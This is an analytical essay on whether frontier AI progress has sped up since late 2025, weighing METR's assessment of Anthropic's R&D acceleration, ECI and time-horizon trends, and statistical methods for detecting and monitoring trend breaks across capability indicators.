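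Models quickly passed 6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, although the lower end of its interval was 5 hours. By May, Claude Mythos Preview was at the 16-hour upper limit of METR's range. METR extended its tests in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is twice the two-part model's ceiling.

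The curve that fit best in February made the least accurate forecast, and the time horizon shows no sign of a plateau on tasks of this kind. The size of the gap is uncertain because the news is second-hand and METR's new suite includes tasks whose human completion times are estimates.

Progress on the OpenAI research tasks that Naam cites was much slower than METR's trend between June and October 2026, when the paper's reasoning component should have started to level off. Those tasks are messier than METR's, which could explain the difference without any plateau.

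The two-part model could still hold if a third technology arrived after February and kept the total rising, and the paper allows for such breakthroughs. But the time horizon alone can't show whether one occurred, so testing this explanation requires separate evidence on what developers changed.

### What outsiders can and can't measure

The reinforcement learning calculation shows that a slowdown in a driver can be predicted before it appears in the data. In mid-2025, growth rates and a budget limit were enough to identify a period in which one source of gains would have to slow. A test on capability scores would have needed months of data from after the slowdown. Forecasting the headline trend from a slowdown in one driver also requires knowing how much of the total progress that driver supplies and whether others can replace it.

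Knowing what drives progress can also suggest where to look for a break. A break caused by reinforcement learning should be strongest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this kind of gap between tasks in METR's November results. Models kept improving on checkable tasks, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

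The leading laboratories publish little of the data that such reasoning needs. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's gains to pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research but does not report how much compute went to each. A commenter on *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a post that relates METR's horizons to training compute, considers the post's data out of date because Epoch AI has no accurate compute figures for recent closed models. Even with full disclosure, analysts would still have to make some choices, such as whether to count a large model's compute in a small model's total when the large model writes the small one's training data.

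Inference compute is the easiest driver for outsiders to track, since anyone who runs a model can count the tokens it produces. Evaluators could publish each new model's scores at several fixed token budgets. If the trend bends at the highest budget but stays straight at a fixed one, longer answers are the likely cause.

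## Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

The public headline trend shows no second break. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier measured almost the same pace, 15.5 points a year, for the period after the April 2024 break it identified.

If the whole industry had doubled its pace in late 2025, ECI scores would be higher than they are now. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached about 165 by then. A 1.4-fold speed-up from October 2025 would have taken it to 170, and a 1.9-fold speed-up to 177. Scores for the newest models are uncertain by about three points in each direction, so the public data rule out a 1.9-fold speed-up for the best released models, but are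 less conclusive about a 1.4-fold one.

Time horizons don't show a second break either. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest tests, and the press reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is slightly longer than the earlier figure of 89 days, though the two come from different task suites.

Most of the evidence for a new break comes from inside one company, Anthropic, and from narrower measures such as TasteVal, whose trend breaks around December 2025.

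### Four indicators in spring 2026

In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd reviewed the case for a new acceleration. He looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, the AECI, but outside estimates put it on trend on the ECI. Todd's best guess was that the results differed because the AECI contained more coding and agentic tasks. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same AECI scores, which Naam had converted to the ECI scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google.

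A conversion that only rescales scores can't remove a bend in a trend, so the two results probably differ because they compare Mythos with different trends. Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own earlier trend and roughly level with the industry's. This happens when a laboratory that was behind catches up, and Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. The converted score of about 161 was probably also slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points instead of the original.

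Todd thought Mythos most likely came four months early because of chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. If training compute rose in proportion, the gain would be about 6 points by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the return on compute. At 15 points a year, that is five months of progress, enough to explain the early arrival. But a company can't increase its compute fivefold every two months, so if a large training run is the explanation, the trend should jump once and then continue at its old slope.

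Frontier AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of that acceleration came from Anthropic's faster-growing revenue becoming a larger share of the total. Todd would count it as a real acceleration if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold annually once it made up most of the total and Anthropic could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI.

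The price of computing power had typically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. The rise could have come from AI systems doing more valuable work on a limited supply of chips, or from a temporary shortage caused by a popular coding product. Todd did not choose between these explanations. He judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but not enough to explain Mythos.

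One of the tests he proposed was whether the next one or two big releases would also be above trend on the ECI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have come out since, and both are close to the old trend line.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, added evidence that outsiders had lacked. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

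METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the later slope on METR's chart as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence other than the AECI. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on compute.

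The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes the uncertainty under one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis. Every version showed some acceleration, but a factor of 1.1 would be too small to change most forecasts. The evidence that the pace rose is therefore much better than the evidence that it doubled.

The choice of baseline is one reason for caution. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the first break, so METR compares the past year with a period when the industry was already progressing quickly. Starting in 2022 would probably have produced a larger factor for the industry. The starting date may matter less for Anthropic, because its models gained 11 to 12 points a year on the ECI both shortly before and shortly after spring 2024.

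METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. If the company's normal pace were 18 AECI points a year instead of 15, the later pace of 29 would be 1.6 times as fast.

The October 2025 break date is also weak evidence of when the trend changed. If the real change was a jump in level at Mythos, in April 2026, a fit of two connected lines could place the break several months too early. If METR fixed the date before calculating its interval, the interval doesn't include uncertainty about when the change happened.

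### Why more compute is an unlikely cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute could still have grown a great deal, but growth at a steady rate adds the same amount to capability each year, so it can explain why capability rises quickly but not why the rise sped up.

In Ho and colleagues' split of the frontier trend, compute that grows about 4.5-fold a year supplies 0.25 of the 0.55 capability units gained annually, and better algorithms supply the rest. If algorithmic progress did not speed up, doubling the total would require 0.80 units a year from compute. Compute would then have to grow about 120-fold annually, which is faster than even a company with plenty of money could buy chips.

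That calculation makes compute an implausible explanation for a lasting doubling of the slope, though it does not exclude Todd's suggestion of a one-off increase at Mythos. METR also saw data on Anthropic's actual training runs. It found no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop further progress within the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it learned more.

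### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope?

METR's chart includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones under the names METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October.

According to Zvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's tests, put the speed-up at about 1.7. The figure rose to about 1.9 when METR added the recent internal models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Zvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included. The system card's figure suggests otherwise, because it showed most of the speed-up without them.

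A one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old slope would also raise the average pace since October 2025, so a factor of 1.7 doesn't distinguish a jump from a lasting change in slope. Only the scores of models that came after Mythos can do that, because they show whether progress continued from the new level at the old pace or a faster one.

dprkay redrew METR's chart several times, once with only public models and once with only the largest model family available at each date. The fit dprkay favours has both a jump at Mythos and a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This agrees with METR that a jump alone is not enough. It also means that METR's single factor of 1.9 could combine a lasting change in slope with a gain that will not be repeated.

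The later slope rests on little data. About six months passed between Mythos and the end of METR's visit, which is too short to reliably detect even a 50% speed-up unless the scores scatter by only about one point. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share their dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay infers that each is a version of the same pre-trained model as its public counterpart. If so, they add hardly any independent evidence about the trend.

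Mixing internal and public models can also exaggerate the slope. Companies usually release a model some time after they finish training it. If a chart dates internal models by the end of training and public ones by release, the newest points appear earlier than they would under a single rule. With a two-month delay, a 29-point gain that took fourteen months would seem to have taken twelve, so a true pace of 25 points a year would look like 29. Correcting for that delay alone would lower METR's 1.9 to about 1.6.

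### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR believes most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess of about 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. METR says this attribution is substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

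The attribution depends partly on self-reports by staff. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

There are good reasons to distrust such numbers. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and he suspects that the heaviest users are the most likely to answer surveys. In a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, and criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

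Progress also speeds up less than researchers' productivity, because a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments, which need compute. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity raises the pace of progress about 1.2-fold. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to the power of 0.39. The table applies that exponent to several estimates.

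| Estimate | Researchers' productivity | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt (Redwood Research), with Mythos Preview | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| Median of Anthropic staff, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2× | 1.3× |
| Anthropic staff, with Mythos Preview | 4× | 1.7× |
| Anthropic staff, with Mythos 5 | about 6× | 2.0× |
| Anthropic staff, with the best internal model | 12× | 2.6× |

METR's guess that AI has raised the pace 1.8-fold requires AI to have raised productivity about 4.5-fold. Staff put the productivity gain from the best internal model at 12-fold, so their answers could be more than twice too high and still support the guess. Greenblatt thought the 4-fold figure for Mythos Preview should be 1.6, which is 2.5 times lower. Dividing 12 by 2.5 gives 4.8, which implies a pace of 1.8. So even a sceptic about the polls could reach METR's number by autumn 2026, provided that staff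 exaggerate no more now than in spring and compute limits progress no more than before.

Kwa (2026), of METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded from several standard economic models that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree and that no one else has checked the mathematics. By Todd's relationship, a doubling of productivity would raise the pace of progress only 1.3-fold.

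A constant slope since October 2025 is hard to reconcile with the change in what caused the increase. If AI accounted for little of the increase at first and most of it a year later, the pace could have stayed constant only if the other causes weakened as AI's contribution grew. A simpler explanation is that the pace kept rising during the year and 1.9 is an average. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, and lists them among the reasons its estimate may be too low.

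### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing from the public version, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that he shares many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. In his view, explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

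Zvi reads METR as implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Because METR saw more, outsiders should probably give its conclusion more weight than the public AECI data alone would justify, but they can't assume that all the redacted evidence supports the same conclusion.

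Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration may be confined to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also considers the possibility that the AECI understates progress, since its growth has sometimes been slower than the growth in what models achieve in practice.

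Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In its August Risk Report, it said the speedup was considerable but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

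### Which claims conflict

Anthropic's August statement does not necessarily contradict METR's factor of 2, because Anthropic described how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas METR's factor covers the change in pace from all causes. With 80% of the increase due to AI, METR's central estimate for the AI part is 1.8, which is also below 2. METR's visit also continued for more than two months after the period the August report describes, and AI's contribution was growing.

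Anthropic and METR disagree about what the evidence meant for safety. Anthropic's framework sets an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, goes further and thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimate is so close to the cut-off that ordinary uncertainty could put it on either side. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is right and AI's share is 80%, the AI part could be anything from 1.2 to 2.6.

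METR's results for Anthropic and for the wider industry also appear inconsistent. The factor was 1.9 for Anthropic's models but 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was improving, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make a comparison that includes them less reliable.

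The lower figure could also reflect a large break at one laboratory. If Anthropic's models count for 45% of the combined estimate, its pace rose 1.9-fold, and nobody else's pace changed, the average pace would rise by a factor of 1 + 0.45 × 0.9, or about 1.4. Such a break may also not show up in the public ECI while that laboratory is behind the record or keeps its best models to itself.

Naam's scepticism is justified if the claim is that all of AI has doubled its pace. His converted scores put Mythos on the industry's trend, and the ECI has stayed close to that trend since. These results don't rule out a change in Anthropic's own pace, because a company that catches up with the leaders must have been improving faster than they were.

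Progress on the OpenAI research tasks he cites was much slower than METR's trend implied, which comes closer to a real conflict. The tasks are from another company, but they resemble the messy daily work of AI research more than most benchmarks do. If Anthropic's models have improved as slowly on such work, they probably help its researchers less than the polls suggest, and METR's 80% is too high. Anthropic's pace could still have doubled for other reasons.

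New models should make it easier to tell a jump from a change in slope. If Mythos was only a jump, Anthropic's AECI scores should rise by about 7 points between October 2026 and April 2027. At dprkay's later slope they should rise by about 12, and at METR's by about 14 or 15. Anthropic could publish those scores even for models it does not release. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands relative to its safety thresholds.

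## Do separate indicators give earlier warning or more false alarms?

The separate series that point to a break since late 2025 may have shown a real change before the public index could. But an analyst who follows dozens of series will eventually find one that bends by chance. Whether separate series help depends mainly on how many parts of AI progress change pace together and how many series the analyst tests.

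### One skill or all of them

Take again an index that averages five skills with equal weights. Each skill's scores scatter independently around their trend with standard deviation σ. If the slope of one skill changes by δ, its own series has a signal-to-noise ratio of δ/σ. In the average, the change shrinks to δ/5 but the scatter only to σ/√5, so the ratio is

(δ/5) / (σ/√5) = δ / (σ√5)

If only one of the five skills changes, the change is √5, or about 2.2, times as clear in that skill's own series as in the average. The smallest detectable change is proportional to the window length to the power of −1.5, so the average needs a window about 1.7 times as long (the cube root of 5). If all five skills change together, the average needs a window shorter by the same factor than a single skill's series does.

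*Forecasting an Aggregate in the Presence of Structural Breaks in the Disaggregates* (Larson, 2015) shows that when one of n similar parts of an economic total shifts, the t-statistic (the estimated shift divided by its standard error) is only 1/√n as large in the total as in the part. The difference matters most for moderate breaks, because tests on either series miss very small breaks and find very large ones.

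Testing five series instead of one creates more chances for a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the tests, as with the candidate break dates earlier, so each series has to pass at the 1% level. For 80% power, the new slope must then be 3.42 standard errors from the old one instead of 2.80, which lengthens the window by about 14%. The separate series keeps most of its advantage, which shrinks from a factor of 1.7 to 1.5.

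When all five series break together, monitoring them separately works better than the factor of 1.7 suggests, because only one has to raise the alarm. The table shows how many months pass before the chance of an alarm reaches 80% if the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. It assumes monthly scores in every skill, σ = 3, a known old slope and break date, and an overall false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

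| Skills that double their pace | Five separate series | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.0 |

Separate series detect a break sooner when one or two skills break, and the average detects it sooner when three or more do. Watching only the average delays detection by almost five months if a single skill breaks, while the delay from watching only the separate series is less than two months if all of them break.

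The analyst has little reason to choose between watching the average and watching the five skills separately. If the analyst does both and divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the six tests, a break in one skill takes 8.7 months to detect and a break shared by all five takes at most 4.8 months.

### When the scatter is shared

These figures assume that scores in different skills miss their trends independently. If the deviations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over n skills is

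σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With five skills whose scatter is correlated at ρ = 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 0.77σ, compared with 0.45σ for independent scatter. A break in one skill is then 3.9 times as clear in its own series as in the average, so detecting it in the average takes a window 2.5 times as long. The average still detects a break common to all five skills sooner, but the separate series need a window only 1.2 times as long. Larson notes the same pattern and adds that negative correlations would have the opposite effect, because the parts' errors would cancel in the total.

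Analysts can remove some of the scatter that skills share by subtracting the average of the other four skills from the coding score. With ρ = 0.5, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.79σ, so a break confined to coding stands out more clearly than in the coding series alone. The plot of TasteVal scores against the ECI works in a similar way. The method cannot detect a break that affects every skill equally, and if the scatter is independent, subtracting only adds noise.

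Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of ρ for AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories is a poor substitute, because it compares whole scores instead of deviations from the trends.

Some noise is inevitably shared across the series, because the same few models supply the newest point in each. One unusually good release, or one tested with a larger reasoning budget, can raise coding, mathematics and science scores in the same month. Five series that turn upwards together may therefore provide little more evidence than one. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when series are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary.

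### The price of looking at many series

An analyst who tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Less careful tests make false alarms much more likely. Ho and colleagues found an average false-alarm rate of 38% in their simulations. At that rate, five independent indicators would produce at least one false alarm 91% of the time, so knowing only that one of the five raised an alarm gives almost no evidence of a break.

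The two main findings since late 2025 hold up fairly well against this objection. The break in TasteVal's compute multiplier had a p-value below 0.001, so even if analysts had tested 20 such measures and reported only the most striking, the corrected p-value would be below 0.02. The harder problem for that finding is that two measures of the same runs disagree.

METR's estimate for Anthropic needs a different correction if people pay attention to it only because Anthropic looked fastest. Correcting for a choice among five laboratories means replacing the 95% interval with a 99% one, which reduces the lower bound from 1.5 to roughly 1.4, still an acceleration.

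Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, so when there are many series, each needs very strong evidence to be flagged. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the series an analyst reports. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values of the n series from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 5% × k / n.

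Suppose the four smallest p-values among 20 indicators are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. Bonferroni requires a value below 0.0025, so only one indicator passes. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so three pass. Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible way to list series worth investigating, since one mistaken entry does little harm. It is less suitable for announcing that AI progress has sped up, because that claim could rest entirely on one mistaken series.

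The best threshold also depends on whether the parts or the total are tested. Larson simulated ten parts, one of which shifted by four standard deviations, and corrected the forecast whenever a test detected a break. Median bias was smallest at a significance level of about 0.05% when he tested the parts and 13% when he tested the total. A shift that large is clear enough in its own series for a strict test to find, while a loose test would add false corrections from the other nine.

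### Choosing indicators before the data arrive

Analysts can correct for multiple testing only if they know how many tests they ran. Someone who looks through 30 charts, notices that one bends and tests only that one has in effect run 30 tests. The choice of scoring rule, starting date and set of models can add uncounted tests in the same way. Analysts can avoid this by writing down the indicators, the test and the threshold in advance.

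In spring 2026, Todd listed five indicators to watch over the following three months, but he gave few numerical thresholds. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a model one point above the ECI trend counts as confirmation or scatter.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing forecasts, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are concrete and suit decisions about safeguards, which depend on what systems can do. But crossing one doesn't show that a trend has broken, because a steady trend will eventually cross any fixed level. For example, a time horizon that keeps doubling every 3.6 months will go from one working week to two in that time.

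Theory can also supply the indicators. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus built a growth model with a singularity, a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. He derived signs from the model that should appear in economic data, such as a rising share of income going to capital, and checked them separately. He concluded that the singularity was not near. An analyst who derives indicators from a model can't pick them just because they moved recently.

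Such a battery still needs a rule for mixed results. If there is no real break, ten independent tests at the 5% level will give two or more positives 9% of the time, and three or more 1% of the time. Requiring three positives is therefore quite strict for independent indicators, but less strict for indicators that share their newest models, because their false positives tend to occur together.

### One break date for many series

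Analysts can pool the series instead of testing them one by one. *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data* (Bai, 2010) estimates a single date at which many series change. For each candidate date, the method fits every series with one mean before it and another after it, then adds up the squared residuals across all series. The estimate is the date with the lowest sum.

The simulations used series of ten observations with noise of standard deviation 1. The mean of each series shifted by between −2 and 2 after the fifth observation. One series was too noisy to locate the break reliably, but with 100 series the estimated date was always correct. The method also located a break after the ninth observation, with only one later value available. In a single series, that value would be indistinguishable from an outlier.

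That could help with early warning, but only if the scatter is independent, or nearly so, across series. In AI data, one observation after the break would be one new model's scores on dozens of benchmarks. If that model is unusually good, every series jumps, and adding more benchmarks can't show whether the next model will be as good. Bai's method also can't test whether a break occurred, because it assumes that one exists and always returns a date.

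His method also covers changes in means and variances, not slopes. An analyst could apply it to the gains between successive scores, because a steeper trend has a higher average gain, but taking differences adds noise. Narula and Dey cite an earlier method that estimates a common break in the trend lines themselves.

An analyst can test for a break in any of the series by dividing each one's change in slope by its standard error, squaring these ratios and adding them up. If the ratios for five series are 2.4, −2.4, 1.5, −1.5 and 0, none passes the Bonferroni threshold of 2.58, and the average shows no change because the gains and losses cancel. But the squares add up to 16.0, and the sum for five independent series without a break would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. A joint test can therefore detect a shift of effort between skills that both the average and the separate tests miss.

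Testing the average is more powerful if all the changes have the same sign. Five values of 1.5 give a sum of squares of 11.25, which barely passes the test, whereas the average is 3.4 standard errors from its old slope.

### Forecasting a total from its parts

After detecting a break in one component, a forecaster still needs a way to forecast the total. Economists have tried for decades to forecast totals by forecasting every component and adding up the forecasts, often with disappointing results. The introduction to *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates* (Hendry and Hubrich, 2006) cites earlier work in which this method did not necessarily improve forecasts of euro-area inflation a year ahead.

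If forecasters knew exactly how the parts evolve, adding up forecasts of the parts would not make the forecast of the total worse, but in practice they have to estimate how the parts evolve. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) count n(n + 1) coefficients in a model where each of n parts depends on the previous values of all of them, compared with two in a simple model of the total. Five skills would require 30 coefficients, more than the 17 points in Epoch AI's first frontier series. The parts may also be more volatile than the total, and their weights can change.

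Hendry and Hubrich (2011), in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate*, recommend forecasting the total directly with a model that includes past values of its parts. This uses the information in the parts without forecasting each one separately. It improved accuracy in their simulations, and forecasts of US inflation before and after 1984 supported the result. The extra variables add estimation error, so Hendry and Hubrich suggest selecting a few or condensing them into common factors. The 2006 paper had found an improvement in some situations but not others.

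Information about the parts helps most when the composition of the total predicts its growth. In the earlier example, a small part of the sum grew tenfold every year. A forecaster who includes that part's share in the model of the total, and updates it each year, forecasts every year correctly. The same approach should suit frontier AI revenue, but the shares would add little for a capability index whose skills all rise at similar rates.

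None of these methods predicts a break. Hendry and Hubrich show that a shift at the moment of forecasting harms the methods equally. Clements and Hendry extend the analysis to a break one period earlier and find that the methods then perform differently, but either can be better.

Larson argues that the important difference between methods in those first periods is how soon they detect the break. He tested this on US proven oil reserves, which declined until 2008 and then rose as horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing spread. The US total is the sum of reserves in 47 areas. Whenever a test indicated a break, he added the latest forecast error to later forecasts, an adjustment economists call an intercept correction. The table gives the typical size (root mean square) of the errors in his one-year-ahead forecasts.

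| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Total alone, no correction | 2.56% |
| Total alone, with correction | 2.16% |
| Total, with past values of the areas | 1.79% |
| Sum of the areas, with correction | 1.65% |
| Switching between total and areas | 1.56% |

Adding up the area forecasts beat the method that Hendry and Hubrich recommend. It worked with a strict significance level of 0.01% per area, at which the test found breaks in four areas in 2008 and seven in 2009. Looser levels made the forecasts worse. Testing 47 areas at the 5% level would produce more than two false breaks a year on average. When applied to the total, the test wrongly flagged one large error in 2008 as a break, which spoiled the forecast for 2009.

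The switching method adds up the area forecasts when a moderate number of areas break and forecasts the total directly when almost none or very many do. This matches the five-skill table, where the total is the better series once most parts move together. The switching method's small lead over always adding up the area forecasts is weak evidence, because Larson sorted the years into "moderate" and "large" after seeing the breaks. Shocks to oil areas are also mostly independent, while shocks to AI benchmarks are less so.

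### Recovering after a break

A forecaster who suspects a break but can't yet estimate the new trend can also assume that the next change will equal the latest one, a method Clements and Hendry describe. Such a forecast misses the break itself but recovers quickly, because it doesn't rely on a long-run average that the break could make obsolete.

For an index scored every six months, the simple forecast adds the latest gain to the latest score. Suppose the pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. Every method misses the first score after the change by 7.5 points on average. The old trend line then misses the next two by 15 and 22.5 points, while the simple forecast is right on average from the second score onwards.

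Adding the latest gain to the latest score makes for a noisy forecast. An unusually high latest score raises both the starting point and the gain, so the forecast error has a variance of 6σ² even if the trend hasn't changed. With σ = 3, that is a standard deviation of 7.3 points, compared with 3 for a forecast from a known, unbroken trend. Averaging the last two gains reduces it to 5.6, but the forecast then takes longer to recover after a break. This kind of forecast is best used as a second opinion until an alarm gives reason to trust it.

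### A monitoring scheme for AI progress

A workable scheme would track the ECI frontier as its headline measure, alongside seven separate series. Four would cover software engineering, mathematics, research judgement and work that software can't grade. The other three would follow the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including unreleased ones if the company publishes their scores. Each series needs one main measure and one rule for dating models, both chosen in advance. Epoch AI's domain indices would not be suitable for the four skill series because they are scaled to the general index.

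Developers can train on public questions, so Sarma and colleagues favour secret test sets and benchmarks with new questions every month. But replacing questions can also create a break in the series if the new ones are easier, so evaluators should run several older models on each new set before adding its scores.

Training compute, tokens per answer and chip prices should help explain alarms rather than raise them, because each additional series that can raise an alarm makes the threshold stricter for the rest. It is less clear whether the automation of AI research should raise alarms. Sarma and colleagues consider it the most relevant leading indicator of sudden gains and want laboratories to standardize how they measure it. Until laboratories do, a change in how a company measures automation could look like a break in the trend.

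Every quarter, the analyst compares each series' slope over the last twelve months with its slope over the two years before. The windows are fixed, so the analyst doesn't search for a break date. A reasonable limit is a 10% chance of any false alarm in a year, with half allocated to the ECI and half shared equally among the other seven series. Divided over four reviews, this gives a significance level of 1.25% for the ECI and 0.18% for each of the others.

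With monthly scores and σ = 3, a doubling of the rate of progress in one of the separate series would have about a 32% chance of passing the test after six months, 86% after nine and 94% after twelve. A 50% speed-up would have only a 22% chance after twelve months. Company series would take longer, because no company releases a frontier model every month. To catch more of the smaller speed-ups, the analyst can keep a second list of possible breaks, with a false-discovery rate of 20%, and examine them more closely without changing the forecast.

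After an alarm, analysts should first run the checks for measurement faults described earlier, such as rerunning older models and comparing scores at a fixed token budget. If these find no fault, the best confirmation is for a later model from a different developer to show the same change on tasks that did not contribute to the alarm.

Suppose that a doubling happens somewhere in 10% of years, and that the scheme detects 80% of doublings and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. An alarm then has a 47% chance of being real, compared with 21% for the method Ho and colleagues simulated. If an independent check confirms 80% of real breaks and 5% of false alarms, confirmation raises the probability that the alarm is real to 93%. If the check relies on the same models, it might confirm 40% of false alarms, and the probability would rise to only 64%.

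After an alarm in coding, a forecaster can give the faster coding trend a weight of 47% and should adjust the forecast in proportion. If coding is one of five skills in an index, doubling its pace adds only 3 points a year to the index, so the index's expected pace rises from 15 points a year to 16.4, and to 17.8 after independent confirmation. The expected pace for coding itself is 22 points a year after the alarm, but the actual pace would be either 15 or 30, so someone planning around coding ability should prepare for both.

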